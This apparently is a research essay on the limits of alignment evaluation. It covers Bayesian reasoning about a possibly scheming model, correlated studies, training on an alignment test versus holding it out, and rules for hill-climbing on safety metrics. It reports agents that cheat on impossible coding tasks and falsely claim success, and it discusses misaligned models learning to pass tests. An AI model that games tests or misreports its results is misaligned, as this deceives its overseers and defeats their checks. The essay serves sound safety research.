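Such an assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. Ten studies each find a reassuring result, which has an 80% chance of appearing if the model is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being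 false. If it is false, a scheming model would also produce each reassuring result 80% of the time. The probability of scheming after the same ten results is then about 17%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make this worse. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots, and they produce more studies than people can read closely. Once agents invent metrics as well as optimise them, a hidden flaw in one metric will affect all later work that uses it.

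Bowkis and colleagues offer limited evidence from current systems. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These agents produced false results under pressure, but evaluators caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in today's models is often easy to spot. Their argument is strongest against treating good scores as proof that a much more capable model is safe. It is weaker when developers use a metric to reduce a failure that people can already observe, such as sycophancy in a chatbot, because they will discover mistakes and can fix them.

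### Training on a proxy or reserving it

A team with a good test for alignment can train the model on it or keep it for measurement. Some researchers argue for always keeping it, because training teaches a misaligned model to pass. Others reply that training might also make an aligned model more likely in the first place. Bayes' rule shows what has to be true for each side to be right:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) × odds of alignment before the test

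Suppose that 20% of a team's training runs produce an aligned model, and that a held-out test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the team repeats the training until a model passes, it will need about four runs on average, and the model that passes will have a 69% chance of being aligned.

If the team trains on the test instead, perhaps every aligned model and 80% of misaligned ones will pass. Passing is then weak evidence of alignment, so training has to raise the share of aligned models from 20% to more than 64% before a model that passes is more likely to be aligned than if the team had reserved the test. If training raises the share only to 50%, a model that passes has a 56% chance of being aligned, which is lower than if the test had been reserved. But a team that can do only one training run, and will use the resulting model whatever the test shows, should still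 prefer to train on the test, since this raises the chance that the model is aligned from 20% to 50%.

The calculation makes repeated attempts look more promising than they are because it treats the runs as independent. Runs by one team share the same ideas, so each failure is also a reason to think that the team's approach rarely works. More fundamentally, nobody knows these percentages for a real model. A team that trains on every test it has cannot even estimate them, which is a good reason to train on some tests but hold out at least one of a different kind.

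### Conditions for a project

- **Whether to climb.** Hill-climbing is reasonable when failures become visible in use and developers can repair them before they do serious harm. Where nobody can safely observe the failure, a team should use the metric to reject methods and should not treat a high score as evidence of safety on its own.
- **How far.** Before starting, choose a second measure from a different source and check it at a few fixed points. Stop when it no longer improves, or when gains on the main metric are within its noise.
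- **How many metrics.** Optimise several at once, and keep at least one out of both training and selection. Two metrics that share a judge, a data source or a key assumption count as little more than one.
- **When to retire one.** Replace a metric when a trivial method matches the best score, when a freshly built test reverses the ranking, or when a higher score would require behaviour that nobody wants. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one to a validation set after each round. A retired safety test can likewise remain useful for development.
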